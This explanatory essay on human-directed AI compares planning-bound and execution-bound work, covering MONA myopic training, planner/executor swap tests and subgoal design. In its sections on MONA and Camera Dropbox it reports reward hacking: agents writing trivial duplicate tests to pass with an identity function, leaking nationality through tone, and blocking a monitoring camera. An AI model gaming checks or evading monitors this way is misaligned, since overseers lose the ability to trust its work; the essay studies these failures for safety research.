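# Planning-bound and execution-bound work when humans direct AI

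## Humans who set the goals, AI that does the work

Human-directed AI is an arrangement in which people set a project's goals and AI systems do the work, one bounded task at a time. AI safety researchers have proposed several versions of it, mostly as a way to get useful work from very capable systems without having them follow long plans that nobody understands. How much is lost under this arrangement depends on whether the work is planning-bound or execution-bound. Work is planning-bound if, given the available planners and workers, a better planner would improve the result more than a better worker would, and execution-bound if a better worker would improve it more.

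*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) is a small example of this division of work. The project examined whether a published method for training safer AI still works when a fallible, learned supervisor replaces a perfect one. Heath, an independent researcher, chose the question and the experimental conditions and interpreted the results. Coding agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) wrote parts of the software, including the training pipeline and the plotting scripts, and ran some of the experiments.

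Planning here means deciding what to aim for, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution means carrying out a task whose goal someone has already set. A subgoal is an intermediate goal that a planner gives a worker as a separate task, such as "write the plotting scripts". An AI worker is an AI system that carries out one subgoal and is not asked to plan beyond it. Whether work counts as planning or execution depends on the level of detail considered, since an agent told to write a test suite still decides which tests to write.

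In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested a looser version, in which one part of an AI system writes a human-readable plan, a person can review it, and another part carries it out. Their examples of plans range from a business plan to a cooking recipe. The person only has to recognise a good plan, which is often easier than thinking of one.

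Myopic training, a related idea, rewards an AI only for near-term results or approval. It concerns how developers train a system, not how people use it, so a company can give short tasks to a system trained on week-long projects, and a myopically trained system can still end up following a long plan.

### Why keep people as the planners

The safety argument starts from reinforcement learning (RL), a training method in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. The reward is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, so systems learn to score well in ways the developer would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. Current agents do this often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, September 2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that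 check their work, or that exploit the tests themselves. It also cites several sources that observe exploits involving more steps, and more complex ones, than before.

The growing number of steps matters because a long exploit usually needs preparation, which can look harmless. Suppose an agent spends its first hour writing tests and the rest of the week writing code that has to pass them. If training rewards the first hour's work based on the finished code, it strengthens any habit that made the tests easier to pass, including writing weak tests. Rewarding that work based only on how it looks to an overseer removes this pressure. More generally, training that never rewards distant results gives an AI less incentive to learn long-range schemes that its overseers would disapprove of.

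The argument is only that there is less reason for a system to develop bad long-range habits. A system could still pick one up by accident or from other parts of its training.

Another advantage of small tasks is that a worker with one narrow job needs little access. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that extremely small steps, each with a clearly limited purpose, allow better sandboxing (running the AI in a closed-off environment) and better auditing. This works only if someone can divide the problem that finely, and which tasks can be divided this way is still an open question.

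*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy for very capable AI and recommends a similar arrangement called "bounded autonomy", in which AI systems would execute only well-scoped tasks with clearly limited resources. Shah, Irpan and colleagues concede that having a human issue the commands adds some overhead, but they think the arrangement arguably gives up little value, because inventing cures or fixing climate change takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call the 2025 paper the best place to read the team's overall vision.

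The claim about lost value is plausible for some tasks and doubtful for others, and it comes without any measurement. If an AI would be much better than the scientists in charge at choosing which biological mechanism a new drug should target, then restricting it to well-scoped laboratory tasks loses a lot of value, however much expertise it brings to each one.

### The price of short horizons

Leike and colleagues described a drawback of myopic training in 2018, well before anyone had tried it on a modern LLM. It concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later outcome, such as which of two hundred moves won a game of Go. In ordinary RL, the user judges the outcome and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. A myopic learner doesn't learn from the outcome, so the user has to know at every step whether that step is good.

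A user can train a myopic agent to do a task without being able to do it themselves. Leike and colleagues give the example of a person who cannot do a backflip but teaches an agent to do one by rewarding individual movements. However, they thought that the burden of credit assignment would limit the agent's "potential for ingenuity" and therefore its performance, and that the user would also become responsible for preventing bad long-term consequences. They expected myopic agents to be good enough for tasks where people find credit assignment reasonably easy.

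Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that a naive version of myopic training might produce agents that cannot plan over long periods, which would rule them out for many intended uses. They propose restoring that foresight through an overseer's judgement.

### MONA, step by step

The best-developed version of that remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues introduced and tested at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's summary (2025), it aims to keep any long-term planning by an AI system understandable to humans.

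Ordinary RL looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that, in each situation $s_i$, picks the action $a$ with the best total of present and expected future reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big] \Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. All the planning comes from the sum on the right. MONA deletes that sum and puts a single number in its place:

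$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval. Approval is an overseer's estimate, made at the time of the action, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. So the agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer beforehand. The overseer can be a person, a model of human preferences or another AI. In the LLM experiments, it was a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

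One of those experiments is the test-writing case described above. An LLM agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and earns reward when the code passes them. The judge scores each test for validity and correctness but ignores how much of the problem the tests cover. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to exploit this gap. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted a function that returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent, with the same rewards for each step, simply called the sorting function. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training, but the MONA agent, with its shorter horizon, did better on the true goal, measured by held-out tests of whether the code worked.

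All this depends on the overseer judging whether a plan seems good without waiting to see how it turns out. In another experiment, the agent summarised loan applications for a later accept-or-reject decision and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make that decision and used the score of the result as the approval, the hacking returned. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, which the frozen model detected.

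MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, such as code that detects the expected test inputs and returns memorised answers. Its inventors advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring. They meant it for later systems whose plans people could no longer follow.

### What happens when the foresight gets worse

The most informative experiment on the downsides of human planning uses a toy environment called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. The agent can hack the reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

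The researchers worked out the ideal policy, which delivers a single box, and calculated how valuable each position is to someone following it. They used those values as the approval, which is equivalent to an overseer with perfect foresight. They then added increasing amounts of random noise to imitate overseers with worse foresight. Separately, they varied the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account, from one step (pure MONA) to the full fifty.

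When the approval reflected perfect foresight, the one-step agent did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. As the approval became noisier, the one-step agent did the task less reliably, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed strongly without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval.

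These results suggest that the short horizon makes the agent safe and the overseer's foresight makes it competent. However, the tolerance for noise does not necessarily extend to human planners. The experiment tested only random noise, which pushed the agent in no particular direction, whereas people who plan badly tend to overlook the same options again and again.

Two theorems in the same paper make the link to the overseer's skill more precise. If the approval equals the value of each next position under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If the approval comes from an expert who falls short of that, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. This is because the agent picks the best single action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, and the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in RL, guarantees that doing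 this at every step never does worse than the expert. A MONA agent can therefore outperform both its overseer and an agent that merely imitates the overseer. But it is only guaranteed to match the expert, so the guarantee is weaker when the expert is less skilled.

Heath studied imperfect overseers in the project described at the start. In the data that the original team released, agents trained with ordinary RL hacked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on sample trajectories to predict intended and hacking behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent also did no hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

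Most of the fall from 99.9% to 11.9% may be due to short training rather than a fallible overseer. Heath's best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and an agent that has barely learned to push boxes has little chance to misuse them. Most of the settings also had only a single run. The follow-up provides code that other researchers can use to run the experiment, but it leaves open how good a learned overseer could become with proper training.

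### Where would a human planner cost most?

The strongest objection to relying on human foresight comes from a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took "Move 37" for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. Shah and colleagues point to more hopeful cases. A developer can often see that a test covers an important corner case, even if they couldn't have thought of the test themselves. Whether human judgement holds an AI back seems to depend a lot on whether people can recognise good plans before anyone has tried them, and that surely differs between fields.

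A human planner would hold the system back a lot only in work where two quantities are both large: sensitivity to the plan and the planner gap. Sensitivity to the plan is how much the value of the result changes when the plan gets better or worse and the executor stays the same. The planner gap is how much better the best available AI planner chooses than the human it would replace, and it can be zero or negative.

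Sensitivity to the plan can be high even when the planner gap is not, as with a self-driving car, which Shah and colleagues use as an example of high automation under human control. The rider sets the destination and the car does the driving. Sensitivity to the plan is about as high as it can be, since a perfect drive to the wrong address is useless. But the rider knows better than any software where the rider wants to go, so the planner gap is negative and leaving the choice with a person loses nothing. The order of two errands along the way is the opposite case, because software may well choose better but the gain is only a few minutes. In Go, both quantities were high. Placing a stone takes no skill, the result depends entirely on where the stones go, and by 2016 the program was choosing better than the best humans.

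## How to test whether the plan or the execution limits the result

"Planning-bound" and "execution-bound" have no standard definitions. Researchers who build teams of AI agents use similar labels, such as "planner-critical" and "planner-limited", but base them on different measurements. A swap test defines the terms by measuring how much the value of the result rises when only the planner is replaced with a better one, and how much it rises when only the executor (the person or system that carries out the plan) is replaced. Work is planning-bound if the better planner raises the value more, and execution-bound if the better executor does.

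How much a stronger planner improves the result can depend on the executor, and vice versa, so a full test needs all four pairings of a weak or strong planner with a weak or strong executor.

### Two invented examples

In a hypothetical laboratory, the planner chooses the questions and designs the experiments, and the executor runs them. The numbers are the value of a year's results, in arbitrary units.

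| Laboratory | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 10 | 12 |
| Strong planner | 40 | 60 |

A better planner adds 30 points with a weak executor and 48 with a strong one, an average of 39. A better executor adds 20 points with a strong planner but only 2 with a weak one, because careful technique does little for an unnecessary experiment. The better executor's average gain is only 11 points, so the work is clearly planning-bound.

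An office that copies old paper records into a database might look like this instead:

| Records office | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 20 | 80 |
| Strong planner | 25 | 95 |

Now a better planner adds an average of 10 points (5 or 15), while a better executor adds an average of 65 (60 or 70). The work is execution-bound because the plan is fairly obvious and most of the value comes from reading the handwriting correctly.

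Let $V(p,e)$ be the value of the result when planner $p$ directs executor $e$, with $w$ for weak and $s$ for strong. The average gains from a better planner and a better executor are then

$$\Delta_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(p_s,e_w)-V(p_w,e_w)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(p_s,e_s)-V(p_w,e_s)\big]$$

$$\Delta_E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(p_w,e_s)-V(p_w,e_w)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(p_s,e_s)-V(p_s,e_w)\big]$$

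The two numbers always add up to the gain from replacing both (39 + 11 = 50 in the laboratory). *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to find which role holds back a team of AI agents. The formula is a simple case of the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain among contributors.

The averages don't show the interaction between the roles. In the laboratory, the better planner adds 48 points with the strong executor and 30 with the weak one, while the better executor adds 20 points under the strong planner and 2 under the weak one. Either way, the interaction is the difference, 18 points. A director who hires better technicians before improving the planning will gain only 2 points and may wrongly conclude that technicians don't matter. In the records office the interaction is 10 points. One would expect positive interactions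 like these if the value of a result were roughly the worth of the plan multiplied by the quality of the execution. The interaction can also be negative, for example when a strong executor notices a flaw in a poor plan and works around it.

### What it costs to keep a human planner

The cost of human-set goals is the value under the best available AI plan minus the value under the human plan, with the same executor:

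$$C = V(p_{\text{AI}},e) - V(p_{\text{human}},e)$$

Keeping a human planner lowers the result by roughly the sensitivity to the plan multiplied by the planner gap. Suppose the laboratory has the strong executor and could hand the planning to an AI as good as the strong planner. If its human planner is equally good, keeping the human loses nothing, even though the result depends almost entirely on the choice of experiments. If the human is a quarter of the way from the strong planner to the weak one, and value falls evenly between them, keeping the human lowers the result by 12 points.

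The records office, also with a strong executor, loses 15 points with the weak human planner. Execution-bound work with a poor human planner can therefore lose more than planning-bound work with a good one. The multiplication is only approximate because value seldom falls evenly as planning gets worse, and missing one option may make no difference or lose nearly all the value.

A weak human planner lowers the laboratory's result by 30 points when the executor is weak and by 48 when it is strong. If real projects show the same interaction, weaknesses in human planning will reduce results by more as AI workers improve, even if people plan as well as they do today. A negative interaction would have the opposite effect, but only if the workers were allowed to depart from the plan, which would erode the division of labour that human-directed AI is supposed to maintain.

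$C$ leaves out the planner's wages and the time that fast AI workers spend waiting for instructions. It also leaves out the safety benefits.

### Swapping real models

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of AI models, a planner and an executor, on 84 everyday computer tasks in banking, travel, team chat and office software. A typical task is to look up a hotel's rating and book a room if the rating is above 4. The planner could look at the accounts and files, but only the executor could change anything. An automatic test checked whether each task succeeded. Dong and colleagues concluded that a weak planner hurts ordinary performance more than a weak executor does.

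The researchers tested all four pairings of a weaker or stronger planner with a weaker or stronger executor in three model families. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the pair completed 29.6% of the tasks. Upgrading only the executor to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised this to 33.8%, upgrading only the planner raised it to 40.8%, and upgrading both raised it to 64.4%. With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini, the better planner added between 14 and 22 percentage points, while the better executor made the results slightly or moderately worse. With two DeepSeek models, all four scores were between 75% and 79%, too close to tell apart. Upgrading the planner therefore helped more than upgrading the executor in two of the three families.

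The upgrade can also be memory added to an existing model. Dong and colleagues gave the agents a memory of earlier steps in the same task. Giving it to the planner improved performance by roughly 10 to 30 points. In most pairings, also giving it to the executor made little further difference.

These tasks are all fairly similar, so they can't show how the answer varies between kinds of work. Jiang and colleagues ran the swap test with the same set-up in five domains: looking up and ordering things in a clinical records system, answering questions from financial documents, olympiad mathematics with a Python tool, open-ended tool use, and fixing reported problems in real software. For comparison, in an older experiment, *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had one model split a question into sub-questions and another answer them, using GPT-3.5 and the much weaker Vicuna-13B.

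The table applies the formula above to all three sets of results. The gains are in percentage points.

| Source | Work | Upgrade in each role | Better planner | Better executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Grade-school maths | Vicuna-13B to GPT-3.5 | +0.9 | +35.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Two-part factual questions | Vicuna-13B to GPT-3.5 | +4.4 | +20.4 |
| Dong and colleagues | Everyday computer tasks | Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | +20.9 | +13.9 |
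| Dong and colleagues | Everyday computer tasks | GPT-5 nano to mini | +17.8 | −5.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | Everyday computer tasks | DeepSeek V3 to R1 | −0.2 | +3.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Clinical records | Qwen3.5 4B to 27B | +29.0 | +3.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Financial documents | Qwen3.5 4B to 27B | −5.7 | +34.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Olympiad maths | GPT-OSS 20B to 120B | −3.1 | +28.1 |
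| Jiang and colleagues | Open-ended tool use | GPT-OSS 20B to 120B | −1.5 | +12.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Software fixes | Qwen3.5 4B to 27B | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Software fixes | MiniMax-M2.7 to GLM-5.1 | +25.3 | +22.6 |

The same upgrade, from a small Qwen model to a larger one, makes work with clinical records look planning-bound and work with financial documents look execution-bound. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the tasks. Each clinical question depends on picking the one correct function of the records system, which is then easy to call. The financial questions require long searches through documents, so most of the difficulty falls to the executor even when the plan is sensible.

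Repeating the test with two other sets of models never reversed the order of the two roles in any domain, although there was one tie. With the stronger commercial models, however, most of the differences became small. On olympiad maths, a better planner added nothing and a better executor added about 3 points, roughly the margin of error on a single score. The results for clinical records and financial documents are more convincing than the rest because the gaps between the roles were large.

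The amount of work in a role is a poor guide to its importance. In the clinical domain, a typical team spent about twice as much money on the executor as on the planner, yet a better planner mattered almost ten times as much as a better executor.

The two rows for software fixes also show opposite interactions between planner and executor. With the Qwen models, the better planner added 12 points when the executor was weak and 28 when it was strong. With the commercial models, it added 35 points when the executor was weak and 16 when it was strong. The stronger commercial executor could evidently make up for part of a worse plan, or at least depended less on a good one.

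#### When the human only approves the plan

In some human-directed AI work, people review plans instead of writing them. Jiang and colleagues tested a comparable setup with models, adding a reviewer that could send a plan back up to twice before the executor saw it. On open-ended tool use, GPT-5.4 was a better planner than GLM-5.1 (80.4% against 69.9% with the same executor). GLM-5.1's score as planner rose to 83.8% when GPT-5.4 reviewed its plans, while GPT-5.4's fell to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 was the reviewer.

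Jiang and colleagues conclude that a reviewer is worth adding only if it could have planned better itself. The evidence is thin (a few pairings, mostly on one benchmark), and GLM-5.1 was a partial exception, since it improved its own plans somewhat by reviewing them. Still, the finding counts against the idea that recognising a good plan is much easier than writing one. If people reviewing AI plans behave the same way, their approval makes up for a weaker planner less than one might expect, and an overconfident reviewer could make the result worse.

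#### When the planners are people

Of these experiments, only Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal (October 2026) compares human planners with AI, as the cost formula requires. It tests how well experts and models plan AI research, with the same coding agent running all the experiments.

Economists have run swap tests in which the planners and the workers are both people. In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned managers to teams in the laboratory and controlled for individual skill. They found that managers were crucial to a team's success. An earlier version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, estimated that a good manager has about twice the effect of a good worker. It also found that people who volunteered to lead did worse than managers chosen by lottery, partly because of overconfidence. Managers also encourage people and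 settle disputes, so only some of their effect comes from planning.

In a related experiment, human leaders solved problems together with AI agents. Their success correlated at 0.81 with how much they improved the results of human teams (Deming, 2025, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*). The successful leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. People therefore differ in how well they direct AI workers, so the planner gap depends on who would do the planning. A company with excellent managers may lose little by keeping them in charge of work that another company should hand over.

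### A plan can be good for one executor only

A plan that helps one executor can confuse another, which the swap test misses because it treats a planner as better or worse in general. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, studied this effect with 500 real software issues, keeping the same small executor, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the same coding tool while varying only where the plan came from.

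| Source of the plan | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The executor itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

A good plan added 15 points with the same executor. Part of the gain probably came from the planner's investigation, since it could spend up to 500 rounds reading the code before the executor started, and an executor has much less left to do when the plan names the faulty function. Thangarajah and colleagues didn't vary the executor in this experiment, so the result shows that the work is sensitive to the plan but not that it is planning-bound.

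Sonnet's plans worked better than Opus's, even though Opus is the more capable model overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Opus's plans may have required more reasoning than a small executor can do, while Sonnet's spelled out the steps. They also suggest that the coding tool, which people mostly use with Sonnet-class models, may suit Sonnet's way of writing. With 500 issues, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the order of the two planners isn't certain.

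*Memento* (2025) reports a wider gap of the same kind. An executor based on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 63.0% of the tasks with plans from o3 itself and 70.9% with plans from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without long deliberation. The run records show that o3 did worse as a planner because it often answered the question directly instead of writing a plan, or wrote long plans that misled the executor. It was bad at delegating, even though it may well have understood the problems better than GPT-4.1.

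The ranking of two planners can reverse when the executor changes. On software fixes, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's plans scored 76.2% with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor, while plans from the small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 55.6%. With GLM-5.1 as the executor, GPT-5.4's plans scored only 44.0%, while GPT-OSS-20B's scored 72.0%. Swings this large between capable models probably depend more on how the models write and read instructions than on which one has the better idea for fixing the bug.

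People also choose subgoals to suit whoever has to reach them. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues use the example of walking from work to a post office. Someone who doesn't know the direct route may go by way of a familiar café, because both halves of that trip are easy to work out, but for someone with a map the café is a detour. In their model, the best subgoals depend on how the person plans the steps to each one. The model explained the choices of 806 participants better than two rival theories of how people ought to divide tasks.

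The cost formula should therefore compare plans written for the executor that will carry them out. The best AI planner for a project is the one whose plans work best with the available workers, which may not be the strongest model. A human manager who has spent months with a particular AI worker will know which instructions it tends to misread, and this could narrow or even close the planner gap.

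### The label depends on where the planning stops

The swap test can give different results at different levels of decision-making, so it makes sense to state the level when calling work planning-bound. Suppose a company decides to sell insurance online, a team lead decides to buy the payment system instead of building it, an engineer designs the connection to it, and an AI agent writes the code. The company's directors see everything after the first decision as execution, while the engineer takes the first two decisions as given.

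Something like this may explain why two of the experiments with AI agents seem to contradict each other. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired "orchestrators" with "sub-agents" of different sizes on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) that reasoned step by step before acting scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They concluded that such systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited", whereas Jiang and colleagues found open-ended tool use to be execution-bound.

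The two studies divided planning from execution differently. In Żywot's study, each sub-agent handled a single request, such as one web search, and the orchestrator read the result, decided what to do next and wrote the final answer. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the planner wrote a short plan at the start and the executor did everything else, including choosing the next search. In one run on financial documents, the planner wrote an average of 634 words and word fragments per task, and the executor read about 239,000. Both conclusions could be right, because choosing the next search counts as planning in the first study and as execution in the second.

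The benchmarks all test low-level planning. Someone else had already written the question, customer request or bug report, so the planner never had to decide, for example, whether a bug was worth fixing. The results show that whether planning or execution is the limit can vary a lot with the type of work, but they provide little evidence about the high-level choices that human-directed AI would leave to people.

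The level of detail at which the human stops planning also affects how much the project can lose. If the director chooses only the product, a planner gap can affect only that decision. If the director also chooses the design and lists the coding steps, the project loses whatever an AI would have done better at those levels too. This suggests that, if safety allows, people should stop planning at the level where AI systems start to choose clearly better than they do. Smaller tasks are easier to oversee, but the human has to plan more to divide the work into them.

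### The label also depends on who is in the comparison

The comparison has to use planners and executors who might really do the work, because almost any work looks planning-bound if one of the planners is bad enough. Flawless code for a feature the customer never ordered is worthless, so adding a planner who misreads every order to the records office or the software team would make the plan seem decisive. Adding an executor who cannot read would make the execution seem decisive instead.

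In Wu and colleagues' tests on grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 answered 20.3% of the problems correctly in a single stage and 65.1% when it first split each problem into sub-questions, although part of that gain probably came from the extra reasoning steps. When GPT-3.5 answered using sub-questions from Vicuna, a much weaker model, it got 62.9% right. Accuracy therefore rose by about 43 points with the weaker model's plan, and by only about 2 more with GPT-3.5's own.

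Żywot and colleagues found something similar with larger systems. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator raised the GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%. Replacing the orchestrator with a model four times the size brought only moderate gains. Someone who tested only the larger model would have concluded that the planner hardly matters.

The two upgrades in a swap test also have no common unit. Jiang and colleagues used the same pair of models in both roles, which is reasonable for choosing which model to buy but doesn't work for a company comparing a new head of research with a new generation of laboratory robots. The company can only tell which of the two available changes would improve the results more. AI planners and AI workers improve every few months and human planners mostly don't, so the label and cost from a test last spring may be wrong today.

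### Good subgoals that make a bad route

Even if a planner chooses sensible subgoals and workers achieve each one perfectly, a project can go badly because nobody considered how the subgoals fit together. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich defined this problem precisely in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper about software agents that learn by splitting a task into subtasks. The paper distinguishes two standards that such an agent might meet.

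A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most total reward possible given how the designer split up the task. A recursively optimal policy meets a weaker standard, in which each subtask has the best possible solution for its own goal, given how the subtasks below it work, without regard to what comes afterwards.

In Dietterich's example, a robot in a room with two doors has to reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The designer defines two subtasks, "leave the first room" and "go to the goal". The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. If the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one, the lower door is the quickest way out, so the best solution to the first subtask leads to a trip of 2 + 6 = 8 moves. Leaving by the upper door would take 4 + 2 = 6.

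The worker makes no mistake in executing either subtask. A more skilful worker would still leave by the lower door, perhaps faster. In a swap test, the two lost moves would count against the planner, because only changing the subgoal can recover them.

A poorly defined subgoal can do much more damage than this. Dietterich describes a case where the robot can also move back west and the designer lets the second subtask end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room, which seems natural because it resembles the definition for the first room. From most positions in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever, even though every subtask succeeds.

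The simplest fix is to assign a value to each way of finishing. If the designer scores the upper door at −2 and the lower door at −6, because two and six moves remain after them, the robot takes the upper door whenever that makes the whole trip shorter. The approval in MONA serves the same purpose. Setting these values requires the foresight that the worker lacks. A computer can start with guesses and correct them after solving the whole problem, but Dietterich notes that this means solving it repeatedly, which may take as long as solving it without dividing it up.

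Another fix is to tell the worker where the trip ends. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that designers using Dietterich's method can do this selectively, by including the relevant facts in a subtask's description. But a subtask that depends on the destination is harder to reuse on other trips.

A human planner who wants to avoid the lower door has to work out the value of each door in advance or tell the worker more about the rest of the project. When the worker is an AI, telling it more has the further disadvantage of giving up some of the safety of small tasks.

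## Choosing well when good options are rare

Some work is planning-bound because the options differ greatly in value and a skilled planner can partly foresee which ones are good. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of how much a better planner is worth in such work.

### What better judgement adds

Suppose a planner must pick one of $n$ options. The options' values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the values differ. The planner scores every option and picks the one with the highest score. The correlation $\rho$ between the scores and the true values, usually called predictive validity, measures the planner's judgement. When $\rho$ is 1, the planner ranks the options perfectly, and when it is 0, the planner does no better than picking at random.

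If the scores also follow a normal distribution, the pick beats the average option by an expected

$$\rho \times \sigma \times m(n)$$

where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of $n$ scores lies, on average, $m(n)$ standard deviations above the mean score. Part of any high score is error, so an option that scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean has a true value only $\rho z$ standard deviations above it, on average.

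| Options considered | $m(n)$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.5$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77σ | 1.00σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25σ | 1.63σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62σ | 2.11σ |

If a planner's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with the options' true value, going from 100 options to 1,000 helps about as much as keeping the 100 and raising the correlation to 0.65. Finding and assessing 900 more options is a lot of work, so modest improvements in judgement can be very valuable.

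If a human and an AI choose from the same options and the same worker carries out the choice, keeping the human costs

$$C = (\rho_{\text{AI}} - \rho_{\text{human}}) \times \sigma \times m(n)$$

The difference in correlation is the planner gap, and $\sigma \times m(n)$ is the sensitivity to the plan. Suppose there are 100 options worth 10 points on average, and the human's correlation is 0.5 and the AI's 0.7. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, the human's pick is worth 11.3 points and the AI's 11.8, so letting the AI choose adds half a point. A worker who got 20% more out of any option would add 2.3 points, so the work is execution-bound. If $\sigma$ is 10 points, the human's pick is worth 22.6 points and the AI's 27.6. The better planner now adds 5 points and the better worker 4.5, so the work is narrowly planning-bound, although the planners and workers are the same.

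Planners also differ in how many options they consider. If a person thinks of 10 options and an AI thinks of 1,000, and both have a correlation of 0.5, the AI's pick beats the average by 1.62σ and the person's by only 0.77σ. People can narrow this gap and still make the decision themselves by having AI workers write the list. But they would then have to assess 1,000 proposals, and a tired reader's correlation may well fall below 0.5.

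The model assumes that the planner must commit before trying anything. Where trials are cheap, they can replace some of the foresight.

### Looking for rare drugs

Drug discovery is a good test case because nearly all candidates fail and the methods for choosing among them have changed enormously. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled it as a chain of classifiers, which are tests that pass some candidates and reject the rest. A candidate might be a molecule or a protein that a drug could act on. If a company fully developed every candidate, regulators would approve $A$ of them and turn down the other $U$, a far larger number.

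At each stage, let $t$ be the share of good candidates that pass and $f$ the share of bad candidates that pass. After discovery (D), preclinical tests in cells and animals (P), and clinical trials in people (C), the ratio of good to bad candidates is

$$Q = \frac{A}{U} \times \frac{t_D}{f_D} \times \frac{t_P}{f_P} \times \frac{t_C}{f_C}$$

Suppose a drug company starts with one good candidate for every 10,000 bad ones, and each stage passes half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Each stage improves the ratio of good to bad tenfold, to 1 to 1,000 after discovery, 1 to 100 after preclinical tests and 1 to 10 after clinical trials. If each stage passes 10% of the bad ones instead, the final ratio is only 1 to 80. Doubling the error rate at each stage leaves eight times as many bad candidates for each good one, because the errors multiply across the three stages.

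A stricter pass mark lowers $f$, but it usually lowers $t$ as well, and the company has to test more candidates for each one that passes. A test with higher predictive validity, meaning that its results correlate better with success in people, lets the company keep more of the good candidates while rejecting more of the bad ones. Scannell and Bosley compared raising this correlation with testing more candidates. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of good candidates among the picks more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested.

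The following figures, calculated from their model, illustrate the comparison. They assume that 1% of the candidates are good.

| Correlation | Candidates tested per pick | Share of picks that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 100,000 | 28% |
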